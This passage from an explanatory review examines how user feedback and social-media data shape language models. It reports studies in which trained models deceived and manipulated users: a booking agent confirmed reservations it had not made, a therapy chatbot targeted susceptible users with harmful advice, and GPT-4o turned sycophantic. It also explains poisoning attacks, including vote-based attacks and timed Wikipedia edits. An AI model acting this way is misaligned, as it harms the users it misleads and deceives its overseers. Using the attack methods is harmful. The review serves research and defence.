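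The student objected to bold text, numbered lists and boxed final answers. The researchers counted a preference as learned when the agent's first response satisfied it in three consecutive sessions without the opening message mentioning it. For the student, this took 11.6 sessions on average when all three users shared and trained one model, and 19.2 when the student trained a model alone. Mem0, which stores notes without changing the model's weights, took 13.4 sessions for the student alone. Across the three users, training was clearly faster than Mem0 only when they shared a model.

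By this measure the experiment succeeded. But the student's preference concerns what other people will believe about the work. The teaching assistant and the teacher both need to know who solved the problems. Otherwise the grades may be unfair, and the teacher's warm comments may praise something the student did not do. Classmates who worked unaided can lose out if the class is ranked. None of these people can rate the conversation in which the agent did the homework. In the shared version, the teaching assistant and the teacher even help train the model that conceals its part in the work they assess.

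The request is objectionable only because of its purpose, which the training signal does not record. Someone who finds heavy formatting tiring could reasonably ask for plain paragraphs without bold text, and a teacher may have allowed AI help. The same reply would get the same score in each case. A provider could add a rule against helping students hide AI use, but the judge would need to know why the user wanted the change, and a student who has learned to ask only for "plain formatting" does not reveal the reason.

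Once the preference is in shared weights, students who don't want to deceive anyone can also get homework help without the usual visual signs of AI writing. The experiment included no real teachers, and removing bold text might not fool one. But it shows how quickly training can satisfy the person giving feedback when the result harms people outside the conversation.

### Models that learn whom to exploit

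Users can also give high ratings to answers that harm them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started mainly from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose safety training kept it almost entirely harmless in three of their four settings.

In each round, the model held thousands of conversations. Another model, instructed to put itself in the user's place, rated them on a ten-point scale. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs down, trained on both, and repeated the process with the updated model. The four settings rewarded different faults:

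- In the therapy setting, users wanted approval for drug use, violence or theft, and rated the chatbot higher when it gave approval.
- In the booking setting, the agent's booking tool always failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it.
- In the advice setting, users were unsure about doing something harmful. If they went ahead, they enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.
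- In the politics setting, users rated agreement highly.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking agent confirmed reservations it had not made. The therapy chatbot encouraged a recovering heroin user to take a small dose before an important evening at work.

Not every user would reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with mostly sensible users. Each user came with stored notes from earlier conversations, which portrayed susceptible users as gullible and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model gave them harmful advice and behaved normally with nearly everyone else. In their summary of the work, Williams and Carroll report that the harm to susceptible users barely changed as the share of such users changed. They suggest that the number of susceptible users matters more than the percentage,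 since a model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training data is about Paris.

This is unsurprising given how the model was scored. Approval raised the score with one group and lowered it with the other, and the notes allowed the model to respond differently to each. It could therefore score highest overall by giving harmful answers to the first group and good advice to the second. The result works like a backdoor triggered by a type of person, although nobody planted it. Training with paid raters gives less opportunity for this, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, whereas a chatbot with personal memories may have a great deal.

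The researchers then looked for the fault using public tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before training. Mixing general safety examples into each round hardly reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, but the test scores still improved. A developer relying on those scores would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

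Filtering out harmful conversations gave mixed results. GPT-4o-mini removed the conversations it judged harmful before the next round of training. In the therapy setting, it eventually rejected almost all of them, and the model still became harmful. Among the conversations that passed, users had given higher ratings to the slightly more approving ones, and training made the model much more approving than any example in the data. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false claims of success, but the agent learned to talk users out of booking instead. It told one user who had doubts about a film festival that watching subtitles for several films can be tiring. A filter that checks examples individually can therefore pass answers that are each acceptable but whose ratings still push the model towards harmful behaviour.

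These results depend on the behaviour of simulated users, whose instructions the researchers wrote. The label in the stored notes was also unusually clear. In follow-up tests with subtler differences between users, the model sometimes had slightly more trouble telling them apart, though half the users in those tests were susceptible. The experiments show what training can do with a small supply of such ratings, but they don't measure how many of a provider's customers rate this way.

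### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' ratings helped make GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic in an update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

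In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. When training sums several rewards, adding another reduces the relative influence of the existing ones. OpenAI also acknowledged that votes can favour agreeable answers, and that users' stored memories had made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

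The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. The user trial relied on votes, preferences and usage, so the agreeableness that the training had increased also improved the model's results in the trial.

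OpenAI knows the most about what happened, but it also has an interest in how the public understands it. It gives its belief about the cause but no experiment that separates the effect of the votes from that of the other changes, so how much the votes contributed is unknown. Still, its account lends the simulated results some support from a commercial model with real raters. The change affected users generally, which helped people notice it within days. A change that affected only a small, susceptible group would have drawn far fewer complaints.

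### From accident to attack

The cause of a chatbot's offensive output can remain uncertain even when a company blames an attack. An older example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on 23 March 2016 to talk with people on Twitter. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day, after it had posted racist and antisemitic remarks. Peter Lee of Microsoft wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that some people had carried out a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability in Tay.

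Microsoft never disclosed what the vulnerability was. Some of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. It isn't publicly known whether Tay's weights changed during those hours, though people often cite it as a model that users corrupted through training.

Today's feedback systems have a clearer path from a user's vote to the model's weights, and the mathematics of that path shows which votes affect the weights most.

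### What a vote does to the weights

The studies in this section use two main methods to train models on ratings. DPO needs two answers to the same request, one preferred to the other. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) needs only one answer with a vote for or against it, which suits the thumbs-up button better. Williams and Carroll used it for that reason.

Both methods start from the same quantity:

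r(x, y) = log [p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)].

As before, p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x. The probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy from before training, is p_ref(y|x). The value r is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.

DPO adjusts the weights to minimise

L_DPO = −E[log σ(β(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)))].

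The preferred answer is y₊ and the rejected one is y₋. E means the average over the training examples, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) converts any number t to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The positive number β controls how far the model moves from the reference. With a large β, a small difference in r is enough to make the loss low, so the model moves less.

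KTO minimises

L_KTO = E[1 − σ(fβ(r(x, y) − z(x)))].

The vote f is +1 for thumbs up and −1 for thumbs down. The term z(x) measures how far the model has moved from the reference on request x overall. It is the average of r over the answers the model now gives to x, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference. The loss falls as r rises above this average for an answer with a thumbs up, or drops below it for an answer with a thumbs down.

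An attacker who can vote but cannot write the answers has to wait for the model to produce the one they want. Suppose the model has only two possible answers to a request, a false one with probability p and a true one with probability 1 − p. As in the toy model of the previous section, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the total that training adjusts. At the start of training, a thumbs up for the false answer raises s by an amount proportional to 1 − p, because a reply the model already expects changes it little. The attacker can cast that vote only when the false answer appears, which happens with probability p. The average learning signal per attempt is therefore proportional to

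p × (1 − p).

A thumbs down for the true answer adds the same amount again, because the chance to give one arises with probability 1 − p and each vote raises s in proportion to p.

The product is 0.25 at p = 0.5. It falls to about 0.01 both at p = 0.01, where the false answer hardly ever appears, and at p = 0.99, where there is little left to learn. One attempt at even odds is therefore worth about 25 attempts on an answer that the model gives once in a hundred.

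DPO leads to the same product, p(1 − p). When a pair contains one true and one false answer, the initial change in s doesn't depend on p. But two independent answers to the same request form such a pair with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% at p = 0.5 and about 2% at p = 0.01.

### Planting false answers with votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) built an attack based on this principle. The attacker has an ordinary account and controls only their own requests and votes. They word a request so that the model is about equally likely to give an accurate answer or a false one, then vote for the false one whenever it appears. The attack succeeds if, after the next round of training, the model also prefers the false answer when somebody asks a normal question.

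The researchers first checked that models would produce the false answers. GPT-5 did so 43% of the time, the smaller Qwen 2.5-7B 47%, and Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 68%. They ran the main training experiments on Zephyr with KTO, mixing the attacker's examples with a public preference dataset that stood in for honest feedback. Most tests used 2,000 examples, 200 of them from the attacker.

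To find an upper limit, they also gave an attacker privileged access to insert finished examples directly into the training data. Ordinary users can't do this, so the first row of the table is not an estimate of what they could achieve.

| Attacker and target | Attacker's examples | False or insecure option chosen in multiple choice | Same in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged access, invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | 97% | 93% |
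| Ordinary account, invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | 51–65%, up from 5% | Little or no effect |
| Ordinary account, false financial news | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7%, up from 34% | Little or no effect |
| Ordinary account, insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |

The range for the invented animal comes from two versions of the attack, with the higher figure from the version that also included the ordinary question about the animal. Scores on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so a provider that tested only overall ability would have missed the attack.

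The attack on facts appeared much weaker in open-ended questions than in multiple-choice ones. When someone asked an open-ended question about the subject, the model went back to its original answer, even when the attacker supplied 40% of the 5,000 training examples. In a preliminary test where the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, false answers reached 16%. A user who never gives the model two options to choose from would seldom see the planted fact.

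The model wrote insecure code in response to ordinary requests. The planted fault turned off the check that a program is connecting to the genuine website, which lets someone intercepting the connection read or alter the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can more easily reinforce something the model already knows how to do than replace its knowledge with a made-up fact. The p(1 − p) rule is consistent with this. Votes can make insecure code more likely if the model already writes it sometimes without being prompted to, whereas a claim about an unknown animal has almost no probability outside the attacker's special requests.

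The attack was less effective under DPO. The reported figures for false answers were 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended questions, which the paper calls comparable to KTO. It is unclear from the wording whether 11% is the final rate or the increase, but either would be far below 51%. The weaker effect may reflect the particular settings, as the researchers tested DPO much less thoroughly. This is too little evidence to recommend DPO as a defence.

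Smaller shares of poisoned data could still have a large effect. With 100 attacker examples among 10,000 honest ones, or about 1%, the model chose the false financial news 73% of the time on multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% without an attack. The researchers conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. They suggest this is because the attacker's votes all push towards one answer, while honest votes concern unrelated subjects and mostly have little effect on it. The inner product introduced earlier, taken between the gradients from honest examples and those from the attack, would therefore be close to zero.

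Their explanation of why even odds work is less convincing. They say the attacker chooses requests for which r is near zero. But training normally starts from the reference model, where r is zero for every answer. The attacker's requests differ from others in that both answers are likely enough to appear.

An attacker who also writes the answers is much stronger, as an earlier attack in *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) shows. The attacker added preference pairs to public datasets, in which the preferred answers mentioned a chosen company or group favourably or unfavourably. Poisoned pairs made up 1% of a dataset built from Reddit votes and about 5% of a dataset of chatbot answers. The researchers trained a reward model on this data. They then had a language model with 11 billion parameters write 32 answers to each request and trained it on the answer the reward model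 scored highest, repeating this three times.

The attack worked in 18 of 24 combinations of subject, sentiment and dataset. Favourable mentions were easier to plant, and in ten of the twelve favourable cases they appeared in at least 95% of answers, including answers to questions unrelated to the subject. This would make such an attack easy to notice. Each round of training increased the effect, because the poisoned reward model selected the answers for the next round.

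A reward model trained on clean data usually rejected these answers until they were the majority. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the reward model's data separate from the fine-tuning examples, so that an attacker who gains access to one does not automatically control the other. This separation would help less against the ordinary user in *LLM Hypnosis*, whose votes are the preference data.

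### How far the results carry over to a large provider

The attacks used open models, and no provider has published enough about its training for outsiders to calculate how many votes an attacker would need. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial services may have safeguards they could not test. They found that GPT-5, a much more capable model, also produces responses that an attacker could usefully vote on, but they did not train it.

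Rating 100 conversations may not be enough for an attacker, even though the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In the experiments, every poisoned example entered the training set, but a provider might train on only a sample of its rated conversations. If it chose a million at random from 100 million, an attacker would need about 10,000 rated conversations to expect 100 in the training set. If the provider instead sought out rare subjects or unusual requests, the attacker's conversations might have a much better chance of selection.

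The attack's effect also depends on how the provider uses the votes. If the provider trains the model directly on them with KTO, a vote on one answer can change the probability of that answer. If it first trains a reward model on many people's votes, the attacker's influence depends on what the reward model learns. The reward model may learn nothing from a few votes about an invented animal, although *Best-of-Venom* shows that a reward model can amplify a consistent bias. A provider could further weaken the attack by removing repeated requests or limiting how much one account can contribute, but an attacker who used many accounts and varied the wording would be harder to stop.

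Filters like those Jin and colleagues used would catch some false answers, since a good reward model should score them below true ones. They are less reliable on subjects the reward model has no firm basis for judging, such as an obscure product or a small local organisation. These subjects also attract few honest votes, so there may be nothing to counteract the attacker. Well-known facts are harder to attack because a model has firm knowledge of them and many users will notice an error.

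Coding assistants look more exposed than the factual experiments suggest. The insecure version often runs correctly, so well-meaning users who judge code by whether it works may vote for it. An attacker's votes would then add to an existing drift towards insecure code. A provider can test for this particular fault by running the code against a website with an invalid certificate, but it has to anticipate the fault, because the model's general test scores don't reveal it.

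## What ordinary social media posts do to a model

Social media posts can change a model even when nobody planted them and no user rated its answers. A developer can continue a model's pretraining on recent posts, both true and false, to keep it up to date with news and slang.

### Where the posts come from

Meta trains on its own users' posts. According to *Privacy Matters* (2023), Meta built its language model Llama 2 without user data, but its consumer AI features also drew on information from its own products. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta announced that it would train on EU adults' public posts and comments, and on people's conversations with its chatbot. Fortune (2025) reported that this would start on 27 May 2025 and exclude private WhatsApp conversations. Europeans can object to this use of their data. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to platform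 policies, reads Meta's current terms as also covering models that Meta develops for other companies.

In 2023, X announced a policy clause that lets it train AI models on the information it collects and on public information (Fortune, 2023). ConductAtlas records the same wording in a later copy of the policy. In 2024, X changed the policy again to let outside "collaborators" train on users' data unless users opt out, which Fortune (2024) compared to Reddit's licensing of its data to other companies.

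### How posts differ from other text

Most posts are very short. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a sample of a million posts from Twitter (now X). Half had no more than about 30 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and only 1.3% had more than 100. Short posts also leave out much of what their readers already know. A reply may make sense only beside the post it answers, a photograph or that day's news. A model trained on the reply alone learns to write short, confident statements without the information that supports them.

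Few posts get much attention. About 43% of the sample had no likes, reposts, replies or quotes, and fewer than 3% had over 500. A developer who selects posts by popularity therefore gets a small and unusual share of the platform's posts.

The people who write posts aren't a fair sample of the public either. Someone who posts 50 times a day supplies 50 times as much text as someone who posts once a day, and people who only read or who opt out supply none. An agent trained to imitate one person from their posts avoids this problem, but it would learn how that person writes for an audience, which may be a poor guide to how they advise a friend or check a contract.

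### The brain-rot experiment

Xing and colleagues tested whether such text makes models worse. They borrowed the term "brain rot" from the popular idea that trivial online content dulls people's minds. They use it to mean lower scores on tests of reasoning, long-text comprehension and safety, and worse results on a personality test.

The study used English posts from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, which ignored what posts were about, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 reactions, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. Under the content definition, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini marked posts as junk if they contained things like conspiracy theories, clickbait or boasts about an expensive lifestyle. Its labels matched those of three human annotators 76% of the time.

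For each definition, the researchers prepared 1.22 million tokens of junk text and the same amount of control text. Because the engagement junk posts have fewer than 30 tokens each, that set must contain more than 40,000 posts, compared with at most about 12,000 in its control set. The researchers mixed junk and control text in five proportions and continued pretraining four models on each mix, updating all the weights. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B (the last number is the size in billions of parameters). All four had already been trained as assistants, including safety training, before they were trained on the posts. The researchers then trained each model on 5,000 general examples of instructions and answers, because training on raw posts damages a model's ability to follow instructions.

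The table gives results for Llama 3 8B under the engagement definition, with two further controls that used the same amount of text. One was C4, a cleaned collection of ordinary web pages, and the other was a random selection of posts. In the reasoning test, the model works through school science questions in writing before answering them. The long-text test requires it to find and combine details in about 4,000 tokens. In the safety test, GPT-4o rates the model's replies to harmful requests, and a higher score means more harm.

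| Text used for continued pretraining | Reasoning | Long text | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Web pages (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Control posts only | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| Junk only | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Reasoning scores fell steadily as the share of junk rose. Harm jumped somewhere between 20% and 50% junk, then stayed about level. The other models changed in the same direction, but usually by less. Their reasoning scores were 3.9 to 6.7 points lower with junk than with control posts, and Qwen3 4B lost less than one point on long text.

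Junk defined by content did less damage. Llama's reasoning score was 76.6 after training on control posts and 67.7 after junk, but replacing a fifth of the junk with control posts removed the whole difference. The harm score rose from 61.4 to about 84 after training on either kind of post, so on that test the control posts did as much damage as the junk.

### Personality scores

The most quoted result is that Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on popular short posts. The score comes from TRAIT, a test in which a model chooses what to do in everyday situations and is scored on personality traits such as agreeableness and psychopathy.

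But the score was already 39.7 after training on the long, unpopular control posts, so about half of the rise doesn't depend on junk. It also didn't rise steadily with the share of junk, and fell to 29.4 when half the posts were junk. Qwen3 4B's score dropped from 21.5 to about 1 or 2 after training on either kind of post, and none of the Qwen models scored above 13 after training on junk. This is weak evidence that popular posts give models a nastier character, because only one of the four models showed a large effect and the measure also changes a lot when the training text isn't junk.

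### What popularity adds

Xing and colleagues also tested the two parts of the engagement definition, popularity and length, separately. When they selected posts only by popularity, Llama's reasoning score was 16.6 points lower with junk than with control posts, compared with 10.0 points lower when they selected only by length. Post length had a larger effect than popularity on the results for long texts and harmful requests.

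They call popularity a non-semantic measure, one that does not depend on what a post means. But the model never sees the number of likes, so popularity can affect it only through the words of popular posts. Their analysis found some differences in wording that might explain the effect. The short, popular posts were more negative and angrier than the control posts, and used "I" and "me" more often, though most of these differences were small. Vocabulary was about equally varied in both groups, and the control posts contained more duplicates.

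Meta describes removing duplicates and low-quality content from its training data. Such cleaning might miss much of this junk, because the junk contained few duplicates and GPT-4o-mini's quality labels correlated only weakly with the length and popularity of posts.

The damage to reasoning was mostly skipped steps. After training on junk, Llama often answered a science question without working through it first. This happened in 84% of its failures by the researchers' main count and 75% by a separate count. For a model trained on posts selected only for being short, it happened in 30% of failures. Posts that state a conclusion without explaining it are an obvious source of this behaviour, but shortness alone doesn't account for all of it.

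### How far the conclusion holds

The random posts come closest to what a developer would collect without filtering. They did no more harm to reasoning than ordinary web pages (C4), with scores of 66.8 and 66.6 respectively. They did much more harm to the model's handling of long texts, since it had been trained on fragments, and somewhat more to its handling of harmful requests. The large gap in reasoning between junk and control posts is partly due to Llama scoring higher after the long, unpopular control posts than after C4. For unfiltered posts, the evidence therefore better supports concerns about long documents and safety than about reasoning, where it applies mainly to posts selected for being short and popular.

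The main tests used small models that are well behind current ones. The researchers repeated part of the test on Llama 3 70B, which lost 5 points on the harder science questions. But they compared it only with the original model, so the result doesn't separate the effect of junk from the effect of further training on any text. Most of the posts also predate the wide use of chatbots, and today's posts may include far more machine-written text.

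The size of the damage also depends on the learning rate. Multiplying it by ten cut the long-text score to 11.6 with junk posts and to 40.3 even with control posts. Dividing it by ten gave scores of 87.6 and 91.9, but the model also learned less from the posts. A developer who trains a model cautiously on posts mixed with better text should expect much smaller losses than the headline figures. Xing and colleagues present their proportions as experimental doses and don't claim that real training sets match them.

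The researchers describe the damage as lasting because further training didn't fully repair it. They trained the junk-trained Llama on up to 50,000 instruction examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, and separately tried more web text and more control posts. Instruction examples helped most. The best repaired models were still behind the original by 17.3 points on reasoning, 9 on long text and 17.4 on harm. But Llama trained on control posts was also behind the original on these measures, by 5.1, 4.2 and 6.6 points, so that much of the loss can't be due to junk.

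Prompting didn't restore the model's own reasoning either. When Llama criticised and revised its own answers, it skipped fewer steps but made more errors. It improved with criticism from GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because the stronger model supplied some of the reasoning. These attempts show that modest, general-purpose repair is not enough, but the damage may not be permanent. A developer would normally have far more data for repair and could use preference tuning or reinforcement learning, neither of which Xing and colleagues tried.

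### Training on reactions

Training a model on popular posts pushes it mildly towards writing popular posts. A stronger method is to have the model write its own posts and train it on the ones an audience prefers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied this method with simulated audiences.

The experiments used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the social media task, the model read a news article and wrote posts intended to get as many likes as possible while staying faithful to the facts. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters, each of whom saw two of the posts and chose one to like. The same method produced sales pitches from product descriptions and campaign speeches from candidates' biographies.

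In the simpler kind of training, the model learned to imitate whichever post won the majority. If x is the article and y₊ the winning post, training minimises

L_win = −E[log p(y₊|x)].

The other kind adds the audience's comments. The 20 characters also wrote down what they thought of the two posts, y₁ and y₂, and the model learned to predict each comment tᵢ:

L_comments = L_win − E[Σᵢ log p(tᵢ|x, y₁, y₂)].

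The table shows the results of training with comments. A 50% win rate means the trained model was as popular as its original version. GPT-4o judged the harms.

| Setting and harm | Qwen: comparisons won | Qwen: texts with the harm | Llama: comparisons won | Llama: texts with the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media: "disinformation" | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 57.5% | 1.60% → 1.86% | 52.4% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
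| Elections: "disinformation" | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections: populist language | 53.0% | 26.69% → 29.87% | 54.9% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |

The paper's best-known figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement. This was the result for Qwen, whose disinformation rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about three more posts in every hundred. For Llama, disinformation fell while engagement rose. The paper's summary figures for sales and elections need more careful reading, because each combines the gain from one training run with a harm from another. For example, the 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama trained with comments, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation reported beside it comes from Qwen trained without them.

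The judge labelled a post "disinformation" if it contained any number that was not in the source text. One such post gave 80 deaths in a bombing where the article gave at least 78. A correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere would also count. The judge would miss a false statement that contained no number. It was weakest on unsafe encouragement, where it missed four of the ten examples that human checkers had marked.

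El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience of characters described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language and misleading sales claims again increased on average. Invented figures in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. On social media, Llama won 55.8% of comparisons with this audience after training with comments and invented slightly fewer figures than before, so higher engagement doesn't always come with more invented figures.

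Real people judged only the sales pitches. They preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result. This supports using simulated customers to predict what sells, but it is weak evidence of whether real users would reward false news posts, since they may know the facts or see replies correcting the posts.

### Why reactions differ from imitation

A model that imitates posts becomes more like all the posts it reads, including the dull and accurate ones, whereas training on reactions reinforces only the traits that distinguish winning posts from losing ones. The simulated readers never saw the news article, so a wrong death toll could make a post more vivid without their noticing the error. Similarly, users of the booking agent in the previous section couldn't see its tool fail.

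A short calculation shows how selection works. Suppose a fraction q of a model's posts contain an invented figure, and such a post beats one without an invented figure with probability w. When the audience compares two posts drawn at random, the fraction among the winners is

q + q(1 − q)(2w − 1).

If readers have no preference, w is 0.5 and the fraction stays the same. If they always prefer the invented figure, w is 1 and the fraction at most doubles. Qwen started at 1.66%, so at most 3.3% of the winning posts could contain invented figures, assuming the training articles resembled the test articles. Yet Qwen reached 3.97% after imitating the winners and 4.79% when it also learned from comments.

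So the audience's preference for posts with invented figures is probably only part of the explanation. The model may have learned a broader habit from the winning posts, such as adding dramatic detail, and made up numbers to match. Or fine-tuning on its own writing may have made it less careful with sources, regardless of which posts it was trained on. Training a copy on posts picked at random from the same pairs would distinguish these possibilities, but El and Zou report no such control.

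El and Zou trained for only one round. A service that adapts its agent to engagement every week would repeat the selection, so even a slight preference for invented figures would compound. Some companies already restrict such training on elections. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's election data for GPT-4o-mini but accepted their sales and social media data.

### When toxic posts help

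Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a case where including offensive posts in a model's training data made its offensive output easier to reduce afterwards. They trained several versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, from scratch. The training data for every version included the same roughly 20 billion tokens of clean web pages from C4. For some versions, they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, in proportions of up to 25%.

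As expected, the models trained on more 4chan data generally generated more toxic text. Their ranking by toxicity changed once the researchers applied methods meant to improve the models' behaviour. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts (RTP).

| Step after pretraining | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, no 4chan | RTP, 10% 4chan |
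|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal activity while it writes. The researchers first find a direction in that activity, a vector v, that distinguishes toxic from harmless text, and then push the activity the other way. This works badly if the direction overlaps with those for unrelated features. Li, Chen and colleagues measure the overlap, which they call entanglement, as

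Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j,

where each v has length 1. If toxicity has an inner product of 0.9 with some harmless feature, removing one unit of toxicity also removes 0.9 units of that feature. In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions to hold them, the overlap of a rare feature fell as the researchers added more examples of it. In Olmo-1B, simple classifiers could also detect toxicity from the internal activity slightly more accurately after training with 4chan. The researchers conclude that a model needs enough examples of abuse to represent it separately from everything else.

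With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up about 10% of the training data, and rose at higher shares. Strong steering cut the ToxiGen score to 2.6 but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. Without steering, an automated attack designed to make the model obey harmful requests succeeded about 80% of the time on both the version trained with 4chan and the clean one, so the toxic data gave no protection by itself. Strong steering reduced the attack's success rate to 38.5% on the 4chan version and 46% on the clean one.

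### Before or after safety training

Li, Chen and colleagues used roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan in the 10% version, more than a thousand times as much text as the posts that damaged Llama. Yet moderate amounts did not harm Olmo's general knowledge, and may have improved it slightly. A plausible explanation is the stage at which each model was trained on the posts. Olmo was trained on them alongside far more clean text, while it was still forming its basic representations, and its training in good behaviour came afterwards. Llama was trained on its posts after its developers had finished that training, with little or no other text mixed in, and then received only a short round of training on general instructions.

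The kind of later training matters too. The Olmo versions differed little after fine-tuning on examples, but a lot after preference tuning. Xing and colleagues mainly used fine-tuning to repair their models, so the limits of that method may explain the partial recovery as much as the effects of the posts do.

The training stage can't explain everything. Li, Chen and colleagues measured abusive wording, but not step-by-step reasoning or the use of long texts, which suffered most in Llama. They also trained a much smaller model, and used 4chan threads rather than viral posts on X. Settling the matter would require giving the same posts to copies of one model at different stages, finishing every copy with the same safety training, and running both sets of tests.

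If the training stage does prove decisive, data feeds pose a problem because they keep supplying posts after release. A developer can put posts into pretraining once and do the safety training afterwards, but each update from a feed would need its own safety training and testing. That would remove much of the saving from updating an old model instead of building a new one. A developer who mainly wants current facts can use retrieval instead of retraining, though the agent still reads whatever the posts contain.

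## Planting content in social media to influence a model

This section covers posts written to change a model, unlike those in the previous section. The writer of such a post controls little beyond the wording. The post has to stay online until a developer or a web crawler copies it, and then get through the developer's filters. Its effect also has to outlast the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The experiments in this section test these steps separately, and none follows a real post through all of them.

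### Changing a page before or after collection

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an attacker would alter it.

Carlini and colleagues began with image datasets such as LAION-400M, which are lists of web addresses with captions. Each developer downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after the list came out. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys one can put a different picture at the old address. They calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

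The researchers also bought several expired domains, served only error messages from them, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out this attack. One domain fitted the pattern of such an attack, but its new owner was only showing advertisements.

Wikipedia is harder to change for long, because volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes. But developers train models on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, and the software that takes these snapshots copies articles in a predictable order on known dates. An attacker can therefore edit an article just before the software copies it, and the snapshot will keep the edit even if volunteers soon revert it. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate from the same research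 that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way.

Moderation on social media has the same weakness. If a moderator deletes a false post an hour after a developer copied the platform's data, the developer still has the post. After hearing from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study added checks that a downloaded file matches the original. These checks can detect a picture that somebody swapped later, but not a comment that was already false when the developer collected it.

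### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to describe the size of a poisoning attack by that share, which implied that larger datasets offer some protection, since even 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could place.

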